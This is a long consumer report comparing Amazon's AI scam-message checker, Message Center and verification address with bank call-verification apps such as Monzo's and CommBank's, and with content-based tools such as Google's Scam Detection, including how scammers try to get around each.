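Scamicide's Steven Weisman told AARP that he is "a big fan" of the checker. He pointed out that scammers were among the first to use AI, and that Amazon is now using it against them in a tool that is easy to reach. Ease of use matters when a worried customer has only a minute to decide, but Weisman's reasons don't show that the checker's answers are accurate.

Whittaker supports Amazon's verification service for a different reason. Even legitimate messages can be hard to verify, so people need a simple way to confirm them. This is a good argument for the checker, because most scam advice teaches people only how to spot fakes.

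Amy Nofziger, AARP's senior director of fraud victim support, wants people to use the tool alongside their own knowledge of scammers' tactics. She sees no harm in checking a message but thinks people whose "gut feeling" points to a scam are probably right. Her advice works well for the passcode call, where the caller's request reveals the scam even though the text is genuine. It is less reliable for a real security alert, which may feel like a scam because it is alarming and unexpected.

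Learning the warning signs also matters because, as AARP's guide to Amazon scams points out, people who don't know what the common scams look like may not think to use the checker. A customer who believes a fake renewal notice, for example, has no reason to ask about it.

Hesse, the most cautious of these writers, finds the feature practical but wouldn't rely on an AI's assessment alone, especially when a message claims an urgent payment problem. He considers it safer to look directly in the customer account. This seems right for payments, orders and memberships, because customers can see for themselves whether a payment has failed, without having to describe the message accurately or trust a language model to find the right entry.

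Amazon says that only it can definitively confirm what came from its systems. This doesn't contradict Hesse, because even a complete record of Amazon's messages doesn't guarantee that the assistant will match a customer's hurried description to the right one. Hesse reports that Amazon recommends checking orders and account information in the app or on the website when in doubt. ConsumerAffairs gives the same advice for messages that the checker can't verify.

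The order history in a customer's account has limits too. It can show that no $2,000 laptop is on order, but not whether a caller works for Amazon. The checker can add information about a call that the order history lacks, but a customer should hang up if the caller asks for a passcode, without waiting for the checker's answer.

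## Amazon's Message Center, verification address and web form

Customers have three other ways to check whether a message came from Amazon without using the chatbot. Message Center is a page in the customer's account that lists messages from Amazon. Anyone can also forward a suspicious message to verify@amazon.com, an address Amazon opened earlier in 2026, and get a reply. Finally, customers can enter a message's details in a form on Amazon's customer service pages and get a result immediately.

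### Message Center

Signed-in customers can open Message Center on the website or in the app. To check an email, they look for it there and don't have to submit anything. Amazon's *How to identify fake emails* says that Message Center has all the email Amazon sends, and that an email missing from it didn't come from Amazon.

Suppose a customer receives a Prime renewal email. If the email isn't in Message Center, it is fake. If Message Center has a genuine renewal notice from last week, the customer can open it and compare the two. The checker gives only a few details of a message, so there is less to compare.

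Sources disagree about whether Message Center also covers texts and calls. Whittaker wrote in October 2026 that it records every time Amazon has contacted the customer by phone, email or text. AARP calls it a log of "authentic communications", which could mean the same thing.

As of May 2026, Amazon promises less on its help pages. *Scam trends* refers only to "authentic emails". *How to identify fake text messages/SMS* lists warning signs, such as a number with a foreign country code, and directs customers to their order history but not to Message Center. *How to identify fake phone calls* advises customers to hang up and contact customer service through the app or website. These last two pages would be the obvious places to mention Message Center if it held texts and calls.

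Amazon may have expanded Message Center since May. But Whittaker was summarising a message in which Amazon told customers they could check any call, email or text, and may have assumed that each route could check all three. Until Amazon says otherwise, it is safer to treat Message Center as a log of emails. An email's absence from it is then strong evidence that the email is fake, but the absence of a text doesn't help show whether the text is real.

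Amazon says it does not send texts about recalls, so customers don't need to verify messages like the fake recall notices that spread in 2026. It lists genuine recalls in customers' accounts, on a page called "Your Recalls and Product Safety Alerts".

Message Center has probably become more useful since Amazon made its order emails vaguer. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon's Order Email Privacy Change Creates a Potential Phishing Trade-Off* (2026), a newer confirmation may say "Beauty item" or "Hardware item" instead of naming and picturing the product. An Amazon spokesperson said the company wanted to simplify its emails and share less customer information outside its own channels. The change also makes it harder for customers to compare an email with what they remember buying. TechRepublic cites no evidence that scammers are exploiting this, but a fake that mentions a "household item"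 now looks more like a real Amazon email.

Businesses that sell through Amazon have asked for a similar log. One seller, replying to *How to Identify a Phishing Attempt?*, a post by Sarah_Amzn on an Amazon seller forum, wanted copies of all Amazon's emails to appear in seller accounts, so that sellers would know which were real. Another suggested that Amazon's emails should contain no links and only tell sellers to log in and read a message. A fake version would achieve little, because a seller who followed it would log in to the real site and find no message.

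### The verification address

Anyone in the world can forward a suspicious message to verify@amazon.com, with or without an Amazon account, and Amazon replies to say whether it is genuine. People can also ask about a phone call by sending the details. Amazon hasn't published the wording of its replies or said whether "unable to verify" is one of the possible answers.

The address is especially useful to people who can't sign in. If a hacker has taken over a customer's account, the customer can't open Message Center or ask the assistant, but can still forward an email about the account. Job applicants without an account can also write to the address, although Amazon doesn't say whether it will check emails from recruiters. They can at least check for the job on Amazon's jobs site, where Amazon says it lists all official vacancies.

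Forwarding an email also preserves details that a description would lose. The forwarded email normally includes the sender's address and the time, so the customer doesn't have to notice the stray "1" in the address or decide whether the time matters. This may be why Amazon suggests the verification address when the checker can't verify a message.

Forwarding an email, however, usually leaves out its full headers, the technical lines that record its route between mail servers. TechRepublic says these can show where a message really came from. Sending the email as an attachment keeps them, and Amazon says in *Report a scam* that an attachment is the best way for it to track a suspicious message. For verification, Amazon asks people only to forward the email. That is probably enough if Amazon looks the message up in its own record, but it hasn't said whether the verification address uses the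 same record as the checker.

The address has less of an advantage over the checker for texts and calls. The customer has to copy out the text or describe the call, as with the checker, but then has to wait for an email.

### The verification form

Amazon has said less about the web form than about the Message Center or the verification address. In its launch announcement for the checker, Amazon says the form walks customers through submitting the details of a communication, gives them an instant result and is available worldwide. The announcement doesn't specify whether customers have to sign in, which details they must supply or whether they can ask about calls.

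A form with separate boxes for the sender, date and wording could prevent some of the errors that come from vague questions, such as whether "a message saying someone hacked my account" was real. It might also need no language model, since software could compare each entry directly with Amazon's record. Amazon hasn't said whether its form works this way.

### An email from Amazon about fake emails

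In early November 2026, *Amazon warnt vor Betrug* (Hesse, 2026) reported that Amazon was emailing German customers about verify@amazon.de, an address for checking suspicious messages. Customers could forward emails to it or write to ask about texts and calls. They were told not to open links, call back or reply until they had checked.

Amazon said it could tell within moments whether a message was genuine, but it didn't guarantee a reply time. It also promised to keep monitoring the affected customers' accounts for suspicious activity.

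Hesse then looked for verify@amazon.de on Amazon's public help pages and found no explicit confirmation of it. He couldn't find out when Amazon had opened the address, so he was reluctant to call it a new service. In his December article on the checker, Hesse described the address as an existing Amazon service, but he linked only to his own earlier report, so the article doesn't independently confirm this.

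The address is almost certainly real, since Amazon had publicly announced the equivalent .com address in September and Whittaker reported a similar message to customers in October. But a German customer who opened the email probably knew none of this, and an unexpected email that warns about fraud and supplies an address to write to could easily be phishing. The sender's address wouldn't have proved that the email was genuine. European Consumer Centre Austria's *Fake Amazon-Mails* describes phishing emails that appeared to come from "bestellbestaetigung@amazon.de" ("Bestellbestätigung" means "order confirmation").

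Amazon's US help page *Identifying a scam* had a similar gap in May 2026. It gave people without an account an address for reporting suspicious messages but didn't mention verify@amazon.com. Amazon may not have opened the verification address by then, since it has said only that it did so "earlier this year".

The German case shows why customers need to learn about a verification channel from a source they already trust. A scammer who gets a customer to use a false channel can confirm their own messages as genuine, leaving the customer more confident than if they had never checked. Amazon describes fake technical support websites that lure customers into contacting the criminals who run them, and one of its US scam bulletins warns of fake customer service accounts on social media. Amazon also tells customers not to call phone numbers they receive in a message or find through a search engine.

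Customers are much better off starting from an app that was on their phone before the suspicious message arrived, or from a website whose address they already know and type in. They reach Message Center and the checker this way, and they can find the form through the customer service pages. The verification address is more exposed, because people can learn it from an email, an article or a stranger on the phone.

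A scammer can put amazon.de in the sender line of an email but can't normally receive email sent to amazon.de, because Amazon controls that domain. So even if the German announcement had been fake, a customer who wrote to exactly verify@amazon.de would still have reached Amazon.

The danger is a lookalike address with an extra word or character after the @ sign. Hesse advises customers to type the verification address themselves instead of trusting links in the suspicious message. This protects them from a link that displays one address and opens another, but not from a lookalike address, which reaches the scammer even when the customer types it.

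A scammer could also fake the reply, for example by sending a "verification result" that the customer never requested. Customers would be wise to ignore such results, and any reply that asks for a password or payment.

Amazon says on its US help page that Message Center holds all the company's emails. If the same is true in Germany, customers there had a simple way to check the announcement itself, because it should have appeared in Message Center. Hesse doesn't report looking for it there.

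### How much work each route takes

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What the user does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message Center | Customers who can sign in | Emails; texts and calls are doubtful | Looks for the email in the log | Nothing; the user sees whether the email is there |
| verify@amazon.com | Anyone | Emails, texts and calls | Forwards the message or writes down the details | An emailed answer, with no published time limit |
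| Verification form | Customers worldwide | "Communication", without a list of types | Enters the details the form requests | An instant result |
| The checker | Signed-in customers where Amazon offers it | Emails, texts, WhatsApp messages and calls | Describes the message in a chat | A yes, no or "unable to verify" within seconds |

Message Center doesn't use AI, so a chatbot can't misunderstand the customer's question. But the customer has to find the right page and then the right email, which should be easy for an email that arrived an hour ago and more tedious for one from last year. The customer also has to decide whether an email in the log is the same as the one in their inbox.

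Forwarding an email takes less effort, and Amazon does the comparing, but the customer has to wait for a reply. The wait matters if the email says that someone is using the customer's account. Whittaker rightly advises people to wait for Amazon's reply before responding to the suspicious message, but they can open the app and check their account in the meantime.

Describing a message to the assistant is probably the easiest option, particularly for a call, which leaves nothing to forward. Details are also most likely to be lost this way, although a form can't recover them either if the customer has deleted the message.

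Message Center is a good place to start with a suspicious email if the customer can sign in, because it shows the genuine emails from Amazon. The checker or the web form is more suitable for a text or call. People without access to an account can use the verification address.

None of these routes protects a customer from a criminal who triggers a genuine message from Amazon. If an intruder in a customer's account orders a laptop, Amazon's confirmation email should appear in Message Center like any other.

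### Addresses that only collect reports

Amazon also has addresses for reporting scams, which are easy to confuse with the verification address. It tells people without an account to send a message to verify@amazon.com to check it, and to reportascam@amazon.com to report it.

Customers can instead report a scam on Amazon's *Report a scam* page. They choose what they have already shared: nothing, Amazon account information, banking information, remote access to a device, or something else. Amazon then advises them on what to do. This helps someone who has fallen for a scam, but it doesn't tell an unsure customer whether a message is real.

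Sellers could confuse reporting an email with having it checked when they used an older address, stop-spoofing@amazon.com. In a forum post from July 2025 or earlier, Sarah_Amzn told sellers to forward an email there if they had "any doubts", which sounds like an offer to check it. One seller replied that they had repeatedly forwarded emails that later turned out to be genuine. Each time, Amazon replied automatically that its security department would investigate, and strongly advised them not to send the sender any information. The reply never mentioned that the email was from Amazon and might be important. A seller who took the automatic warning to mean that the email was fake could have ignored a genuine request.

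The assistant was still recommending the address in September 2026, when it told AARP to forward the invented email there. A reporting address was appropriate because the assistant had already called the email a scam, but a customer who wanted a second opinion would need to write to verify@amazon.com instead.

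## How Amazon uses reports and removes fake websites

The checker can't help customers who never doubt the message, such as someone who believes a fake recall notice and taps the link. Whittaker points out that scammers count on people not taking the extra minute to check. Because fewer people doubt a convincing fake, the checker probably gets the fewest questions about the scams that work best.

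Amazon responds that it also acts before customers ask. It looks for fake websites and has them removed, along with scammers' phone numbers, and it takes impersonators to court. This can protect even a trusting customer, because a link to a removed site no longer works.

In Gmail, Yahoo and other common email services, Amazon also marks its genuine emails with its smile logo, which appears next to them in the inbox. Customers don't have to ask anything, but they have to notice when the logo is missing, and a trusting customer probably won't.

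### Every check is also a report

When a customer asks the checker about a message, Amazon automatically reports the message to its customer protection and enforcement team, so the customer doesn't have to fill in a separate form. The team consists of lawyers and cybercrime investigators, according to Amazon's *2025 Update* (2025), a running log of its legal actions.

This answers the objection fairly well, because one doubtful customer can protect others. Suppose a scammer texts a fake recall notice to thousands of people, and one of them gives the checker the link. Amazon says it can take down reported phishing websites in "just a few hours". Anyone who taps the link after the site is taken down is safe. But people tend to read texts soon after they arrive, so many victims may already have typed in their passwords by then.

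A report's usefulness also depends on what the customer types. Amazon's sample question about a delivery problem contains no link or phone number, and investigators can't remove a website without its address. This may be why Amazon still guides customers to report a message directly when the checker can't verify it. Customers can make a report more useful by including the sender's number or address and copying the link without opening it.

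Amazon reports every submission to its enforcement team, whatever the checker's answer, so the team also receives genuine messages. The checker's answers could help the team sort these reports, but Amazon doesn't say whether it uses them this way. Discarding every message the checker confirms as genuine would be a mistake, because a genuine passcode that the customer didn't request may be the first sign of an account break-in.

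Amazon also uses customers' reports to follow trends. In the UK, it saw phone scams rise by 71% from February to March 2025 and overtake email scams. The checker could make such trends harder to interpret, because if it makes asking about suspicious messages easier, the number of reports may rise even if the number of scams doesn't.

Amazon says in *Protecting Consumers from Impersonation Scams* that its tools get better at identifying scammers as people report more scams. That is plausible, but Amazon gives no figures to support it.

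### What Amazon keeps

In its launch announcement, Amazon doesn't say what the automatic report contains, how long it keeps the report or which privacy terms apply.

Under Amazon's general rules for the assistant, described in *About Alexa for Shopping*, the company handles personal information according to the Amazon.com Privacy Notice, and customers can review their shopping conversations on the "Review Alexa History" page. In the privacy notice, Amazon says it receives and stores any information that customers provide in relation to its services, which is broad enough to cover a suspicious text pasted into the chat.

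Customers can delete their typed requests, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. If they choose "Don't save", Amazon deletes their voice recordings but keeps typed requests until they have been inactive for 30 days, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. Amazon therefore still keeps questions typed to the checker for about a month.

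These rules cover the customer's chat history. The enforcement team may need to keep its copy much longer, since a lawsuit can take years. Amazon doesn't say whether deleting the chat also deletes the report, so it is safer to assume that it doesn't.

A genuine message may reveal what somebody bought, and a fake one may contain the recipient's name and home address. Amazon's *Changes to the Privacy Notice* lists advertising as one use of personal information, but Amazon doesn't say whether questions to the checker can influence the adverts a customer sees.

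Amazon doesn't mention any way to use the checker without making a report. Customers who don't want to make a report can look for an email in Message Center instead. Those who use the checker should leave out card numbers, passwords and the digits of any passcode.

### How SENTRIX finds fake websites

Besides using reports, Amazon looks for phishing websites with SENTRIX, an AI system it launched in 2025, according to its *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026). An Amazon article describes how the system works.

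SENTRIX first uses another company's search software to monitor results from Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and other sources, and automatically passes on any web address that looks risky. This suits scams that people find through search. In 2023, for example, Amazon sued four groups whose websites posed as Prime Video customer support. People found these sites when they looked for help with their streaming devices. The sites told them to call a number, where scammers sold them "upgrades" that didn't exist.

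A detection system based on a large language model then analyses the text at each address, as well as the logos, page layout and other graphics, because a fake page may closely copy Amazon's design. The system combines this analysis with "contextual data", which Amazon doesn't explain, and gives the address a risk level.

SENTRIX checks a page's content, whereas the scam-message checker searches Amazon's record. Amazon knows which web addresses it owns, so a page at any other address that asks for an Amazon password is highly suspicious. But news sites and product reviewers also show Amazon's logo, and SENTRIX has to distinguish them from impostors.

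SENTRIX sends the addresses with the highest risk level to an outside verification service, where people review them before any takedown, because a mistake could take an honest business offline. Amazon doesn't say how often the reviewers overrule the system.

If the reviewers agree that the site is fraudulent, the takedown can begin. Amazon can't shut down a website on someone else's servers, so it generally needs the hosting company or the domain registrar to act. SENTRIX tracks the results of the reviews and takedowns, and Amazon uses them to improve the system. SENTRIX originally covered only English and Japanese sites but now handles more languages.

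Amazon says SENTRIX analyses more than 50,000 suspicious addresses a week and detects potential phishing sites less than 24 hours after they appear. At that rate, it would analyse about 2.6 million addresses a year. Amazon started takedowns of about 70,000 phishing websites in 2025, including those that customers reported. Even if SENTRIX had found all of them, fewer than 3% of the addresses it analysed would have led to a takedown. This is a rough estimate, because SENTRIX may analyse some addresses more than once and may not have kept up that pace all year, but the number of addresses it analyses is still a poor guide to how many fake sites it finds.

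### Sites that escape or come back

Search engines are a poor place to look for a page that scammers send only by text. The criminals behind the recall texts don't need their login page to appear on Google and have good reason to keep it out of the results. SENTRIX's "other sources" may include some of these pages, but Amazon doesn't name those sources. Customer reports that include the link are probably a better way to find the pages.

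Other sites hide from automated scanners. According to a report by the internet security company Akamai, summarised in *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026), some fraudulent sites show scanners harmless material and show the scam only to likely victims, whom they identify by location and browser. SENTRIX can't detect the scam if it gets the harmless version.

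Scammers also register lookalike addresses in bulk and leave them unused for weeks or months, which can give the addresses a clean reputation. Amazon doesn't say whether its 24 hours start when a scammer registers the address, when the fake page goes up or when the page first appears in search results. For an address left unused, these dates could be months apart.

Scammers can replace a fake website within hours of its takedown because they reuse their page designs and payment systems. Akamai found one retail scam that used more than 1,200 lookalike web addresses, all on a single IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). If Amazon takes most of a day to detect each new site and a few more hours to remove it, scammers can easily keep one online.

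Akamai's example isn't specifically about Amazon, but the same method would work with any well-known brand. However, an investigator who finds one of the sites could use the shared IP address to find the rest. Amazon acknowledges that "no system can catch every threat".

### What the takedown totals show

The newest full-year totals are for 2025. The table compares them with Amazon's figures for 2022 and 2024, which are also rounded minimums.

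| Year | Phishing websites | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 55,000 | 12,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 14,000 |

The number of website takedowns that Amazon "initiated" rose by about 27% from 2024 to 2025, but an initiated takedown doesn't necessarily mean the website went offline. Amazon also says that SENTRIX and similar measures increased successful takedowns of web addresses by more than 10% in 2025, but it doesn't say how many succeeded in either year. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, because one website can have many addresses.

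More takedowns could mean that Amazon is finding a larger share of the fake sites, or that scammers are making more of them. We can't tell which without knowing how many fake sites exist, and nobody has a full count. *Nearly 7,000 fake Amazon domains registered ahead of Prime Day 2026* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 6,843 new Amazon-themed domains between December 2025 and June 2026. In the first week of June, Check Point flagged one in 13 as malicious.

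Amazon's total for 2025 works out to about 35,000 websites every six months, roughly five times Check Point's count. The two counts cover different periods, but the gap suggests that many fake sites don't have Amazon's name in their address. The address in the recall text that Knutsson examined, for example, was a jumble of letters. Amazon may also count several websites on the same domain.

The totals also don't measure how much money takedowns save. Suppose a scammer texts a link to 10,000 people, 50 of them enter their card details that afternoon, and Amazon removes the site the next morning. That counts as one takedown, the same as removing a site that nobody had visited. Figures for how long the sites stayed up and how many people entered their details would be more informative, but Amazon doesn't publish them.

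US impersonation losses nearly tripled in the FTC's figures. That increase doesn't show that Amazon's takedowns failed, because most of the losses had nothing to do with Amazon and the total might have been higher without the takedowns.

Removing a phone number works against scams that ask the victim to call back, since that number has to reach the scammer, but it does little against callers who spoof someone else's number. For incoming calls, Amazon says its "proactive enforcement" prevented millions of suspected scam calls in 2025. This could be its best answer to the objection, because customers can't be fooled by calls they never receive. But Amazon doesn't explain how it stopped the calls or how it knew they were scams.

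### Lawsuits and arrests

Criminals can replace a website in hours, so Amazon also pursues the people behind the scams. In July and October 2025, it won two cases in UK courts against people who had posed as its representatives to get personal information and payments from customers. According to Amazon's *Cross-border enforcement against impersonation scammers*, these were default judgments, which courts can give when defendants don't contest a case. The courts found the defendants liable and issued injunctions against them, but left damages to hearings in 2026.

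In February 2025 a US federal court in California awarded Amazon a much larger sum, $36.4 million, against nearly 20 people and their associated companies. They had falsely claimed a connection with Amazon's publishing services and charged authors for poor or non-existent work. This was also a default judgment, and it came about 16 months after Amazon sued. Amazon may never collect the full amount, and it said it might use "any damages recovered" to help victims.

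Police can shut down an operation more quickly. On 30 September 2026, police in Kolkata raided a call centre whose staff allegedly posed as technical support for companies such as Amazon and Apple. IANS's *Bengal* (2026) reports that they arrested 24 people and seized 53 desktop computers and the callers' scripts. Police put US victims' losses at about 300 million rupees and were still trying to identify the organiser. About two weeks later, Rediff's *Police Bust Illegal Call Centre In Lonavala, Arrest 20 For Defrauding Foreigners* (2026) reported another raid in western India, on a call centre where callers had posed as Amazon and Google representatives and threatened people with invented drug cases.

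Arrests may not end the problem either. Amazon admits that when it shuts down one criminal operation, the people behind it "simply restart elsewhere".

In 2023 Amazon and Microsoft combined what they knew and gave evidence to India's Central Bureau of Investigation, which then raided call centres that had targeted more than 2,000 of the two companies' customers. Customers' questions to the checker could help in similar cases, especially if they include the caller's number and the time of the call.

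## Banks that confirm in their app whether they are calling

Several banks let customers check in their app, during a call, whether the bank is really on the line. Monzo, a British digital bank, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) both introduced this check in 2023. Monzo's customers open the app to see a status showing whether the bank is calling them. CommBank's customers ask the caller to send a notification through the bank's app, which a scammer shouldn't be able to do.

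### Monzo's call status

Monzo promises never to call customers without arranging it first in the app's chat. If someone claiming to be from its fraud team calls without arranging it and warns that a payment is about to leave the account, the customer has reason to be suspicious before checking anything.

The customer opens the Monzo app during the call. If a Monzo employee is on the line, the screen shows "Talking to you now" and the employee's first name. If not, Monzo displays "We're not talking to you" and tells the customer to hang up on anyone who claims to be from the bank. The customer can then tap the status to report the call.

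If the phone is offline, the app can't check and shows a different message. In that case, Monzo advises customers not to speak to anyone who claims to be from the bank until they are back online. This is stricter than Amazon's approach. When its checker can't verify a message, Amazon asks for more details.

Monzo can do this because it built its own app and phone system. *Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, 2024), an article on Google's blog for Android developers, explains that the two systems exchange details of customer service calls in real time.

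Finding the status may be the hardest part. Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023) said that the status was in the privacy settings and that the bank wanted to put it somewhere more visible. A May 2026 help page for Irish customers directed them to the app's Home screen, but a June 2026 page still directed customers to "Privacy & security" in the settings. The status may well appear in both places. Customers should look for it before they need it, because searching through menus is difficult while a stranger is telling them to hurry.

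### CommBank's CallerCheck

According to CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?*, a CommBank customer who gets the same call has to ask the caller to use CallerCheck. A real employee then sends a notification to the customer's CommBank app. The customer taps it, logs in, opens the message about the call and selects "Yes, I want to continue". The employee then confirms that the verification is complete. This also works for a call to a landline, since the notification goes to the app.

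The exchange also identifies the customer to the bank. CommBank (2023) said at launch that logging in would remove the need to give personal information over the phone. This is an advantage over Monzo's system, because Monzo's staff still ask security questions on genuine calls. Scammers ask similar questions, and a customer used to answering them may be easier to fool.

If the caller is a fraudster, CommBank's customers get no notification. Monzo's customers get an explicit warning, but CommBank's have to infer the fraud from the missing notification, which the caller can blame on a delay. CommBank tells customers who are unsure to hang up and call the bank on its official number.

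A notification can also arrive when the customer isn't on a call with the bank, which could be a mistake or a sign that somebody is posing as the customer. CommBank recommends selecting "No", which puts the customer in touch with its fraud team. The bank also locks access to the app and to NetBank, its online banking service.

CallerCheck requires a fairly recent version of the CommBank app and doesn't work in the CommBiz Mobile or CommSec apps. CommBank still recommended it in a scam alert from September 2026 or later.

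Other banks use one of these two designs. Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool* lists Starling, Revolut and Nationwide as British providers that show a call status, while Barclays customers ask the caller to send a notification. ABN AMRO's *Bank helpdesk fraud* describes a similar check in the Netherlands, which customers also have to request, and advises them to use it even if they don't doubt the caller. Customers of many British banks without such a feature can hang up and dial 159, a hotline that connects them to their bank.

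### What the figures count

By September 2023, Monzo's customers were using the call status to report about 700 suspected frauds a month. Monzo has since described these as fraud attempts that customers "avoid" thanks to the feature. That overstates the feature's effect, because some of those customers would have hung up anyway. Monzo doesn't estimate how much money the feature has saved.

Monzo told Which? in early 2026 that customers had reported more than 18,000 fraud attempts through the status since its launch. That is about 640 a month since September 2023, or slightly fewer counting from the launch, so reporting seems to have stayed roughly level. The total doesn't measure how many customers took a fake call without checking the status.

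CommBank's figure is much larger but is less informative about fraud. CommBank (2024) reports that customers used CallerCheck 3.8 million times between July 2023 and June 2024, or more than 10,000 times a day. The bank doesn't separate the calls it made from those it received, when staff use the same feature to identify the customer. A scammer who can't send the notification wouldn't add to the total, so nearly all of these uses were probably routine checks on genuine calls.

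CommBank's customers lost half as much to scams in that financial year as in the one before. The bank credited a range of measures, including NameCheck, which warns customers when an account name may not match the account details they entered. It estimated that NameCheck had prevented more than A$40 million in scam payments, but gave no such estimate for CallerCheck. Martin's *CBA scam losses drop 76%* reported a larger fall since losses peaked in the second half of 2022. CallerCheck launched soon after that peak, in February 2023, so it could have contributed to the fall, but the bank was also adding other defences.

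When Nationwide (2026) announced its status display, Call Checker, it also claimed to prevent £300,000 in losses a month. That figure is for an older service, Scam Checker, in which customers discuss a doubtful payment with staff.

Broader scam trends don't show whether call confirmation works either. Revolut's *Consumer Security and Financial Crime Report FY25* found that impersonation scams declined in the UK in 2025, and credited consumer awareness and action by banks. But across Revolut's markets, the average loss to an impersonation scam rose by 6%, while the average loss across all scams fell by 27%. To measure the effect of call confirmation, a bank would have to compare similar customers with and without it, and none of these banks has reported doing so.

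### Callers who talk the victim out of checking

A scammer can get around an accurate call status by persuading the customer not to believe it. Monzo warns that callers may blame a technical issue or claim to belong to a specialist team whose calls don't show up. It tells customers that "the call status doesn't lie" and that they should hang up and report the call whatever the caller says. Because this rule has no exceptions, it is easier to follow under pressure than one that requires the customer to judge each excuse.

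The caller may also suggest a different, useless check. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, ruled on one such case in *DRN-5214775*. Miss H, a Monzo customer, got a call in February 2024 from someone who invited her to verify the number by searching for it. It matched one of Monzo's numbers, which turned out to be for its insurance portal. A second scammer then called, posing as her other bank, and persuaded her to move her savings to her Monzo account. She then approved a £4,900 card payment in the Monzo app because the caller told her this would stop a direct debit.

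Monzo had offered the call status for at least five months by then, and it should have shown that nobody from the bank was talking to Miss H. The ruling doesn't mention the call status. She got her money back only because the ombudsman ordered Monzo to refund her, with interest.

Speed also helps the scammer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5304423*, a fake Monzo employee got a customer to make four card payments totalling £4,465 within eleven minutes in July 2024. The ombudsman didn't think the customer could reasonably have verified the request in that time. This ruling doesn't mention the app's call status either, although checking the status takes seconds. A customer who has never heard of this feature is unlikely to discover it during such a call.

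Banks can reduce this problem by showing the call status automatically. Starling shows it on the payment screen, and Revolut's app detects when the customer is on a call and shows whether the other person is a Revolut agent. Even then, some people may ignore the warning. In a survey described in CommBank's *Why scams still succeed*, 30% of scam victims suspected a scam but went ahead anyway.

A more sophisticated attack could make the bank's own app appear to support the scammer. *Banks don't rush, scammers do*, a joint release by the Australian Federal Police and CommBank, describes criminals who work in pairs. One calls the bank pretending to be the victim, while the other calls the victim pretending to be the bank. They pass information between the two calls to get through security checks.

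The police don't mention CallerCheck, but this scam could exploit it. If the bank's employee used CallerCheck to try to identify the first scammer, the victim would receive a genuine notification, which the second scammer could present as proof. The victim's best chance would be to notice that the question in the app was about a call to the bank, not from it. A customer who has called the bank confirms with "Yes, I did", while one who has received a call selects "Yes, I want to continue". A victim who answered no would lock the account and alert the fraud team.

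CommBank responds partly by teaching customers what to listen for. Its *Stay aware of the latest scams and alerts* lists warning signs that include long pauses and the sound of another person coaching the caller. The bank also tells customers never to approve a payment in the app unless they understand exactly what they are authorising.

The same trick might work on Monzo's status if it shows "Talking to you now" whenever an employee is speaking to someone who claims to be the customer. Monzo doesn't say whether the caller has to pass the security questions first. The employee's name would be little help, since the scammer could repeat it to the customer. Monzo's promise to arrange every call in the chat is probably better protection against this.

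### A fixed status and a conversational answer

When a customer opens Monzo's app during a call, the login identifies the customer, and the only call to check is the one in progress. The software just has to check whether an employee is on the phone to that customer and display one of a few fixed messages. The customer doesn't have to describe anything, so no AI is needed to interpret a description.

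Amazon's checker has a harder task than the banks' apps because it must first identify the message or call from the customer's description, and it may pick the wrong one. The wording of its replies can also vary. Its reply about an email AARP had invented was much blunter than the reply Amazon had published, while Monzo's customers see the same few messages every time.

| Situation | Monzo's call status | CommBank's CallerCheck | Amazon's checker |
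|---|---|---|---|
| The company is on the phone now | "Talking to you now", with a name | A notification for the customer to confirm | Yes, if the description matches the record |
| A scammer is on the phone now | "We're not talking to you" | No notification | No, or "unable to verify" |
| The call ended yesterday | No answer about that call | No answer about that call | An answer based on the description |
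| The customer has a suspicious text or email | Not covered | Not covered | An answer based on the description |

Mistakes also tend to do less harm with a live status. If Monzo's app wrongly told a customer to hang up on a real employee, the two could arrange another call in the chat. But a customer may ignore a break-in if Amazon's checker wrongly rejects a security alert.

Amazon's checker gives less certain answers than Monzo's call status, but customers can ask it about far more. The scammer who called Miss H mentioned a text from two months earlier and told her that clicking its link had exposed her details. Monzo's call status couldn't have helped her with that text, but a tool like Amazon's might have if she had asked about it before tapping the link. Neither tool would have identified the person posing as her other bank, because each company can confirm only its own communications.

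A fixed display can cover some past calls. The app of AMP Bank GO, an Australian digital bank, shows the customer's most recent verified call or the message "We've never called you", according to Broker News' *AMP Bank GO adds caller verification to fight scams*. This works well for a bank that seldom calls. Amazon may send a customer several messages in a day, so the message in question must be matched to the right entry in the record. The customer does this by eye in Message Center, and the assistant does it from a description in the checker.

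Checking a call in progress doesn't require that step. If Amazon's phone system can report calls in real time, Amazon could presumably add a call status like Monzo's to its shopping app and keep the chatbot for everything else.

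## AI tools that judge a message by its content

The banks' apps and Amazon's checker can each verify contact from only one company. A content check can judge a message from anyone because it relies on what is visible in the message instead of the supposed sender's records. But it can only estimate whether a message is a scam, since genuine messages can look suspicious and some scams have no obvious flaws.

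*Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical case, in which researchers gave several language models a fake Facebook notice about a sign-in from a new device. It looked genuine at first glance, but the sender's address wasn't at facebook.com, and the "Report the user" button led to a fraudulent website. All the models found something suspicious. One of them, Llama 3.1, was made by Facebook's parent company, Meta, but it had no access to Facebook's records and worked only from the email.

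### Google's warnings on Android phones

Google's Scam Detection warns people automatically. It is part of Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, and is on by default. It could therefore help a trusting customer who would never think to use Amazon's checker.

Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in conversations with people who aren't in the user's contacts. If it finds one, it warns the user that the message is probably a scam, and the user can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. Google designed the tool mainly for scams that begin innocently and turn harmful over several messages.

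Google said at launch that all message processing stays on the phone. But on a help page about its wider spam protection, which includes Scam Detection, Google says that Google Messages uploads links to Google to check whether they are malicious. Google says it may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages and use what it learns to improve its AI.

Google has since added an optional setting called Enhanced Protection. Li (2026) reported in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* that it was reaching users on 23 October. The setting sends conversations with unknown senders to Gemini, Google's AI model, in the cloud, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*. Google says it encrypts this data and can't read it.

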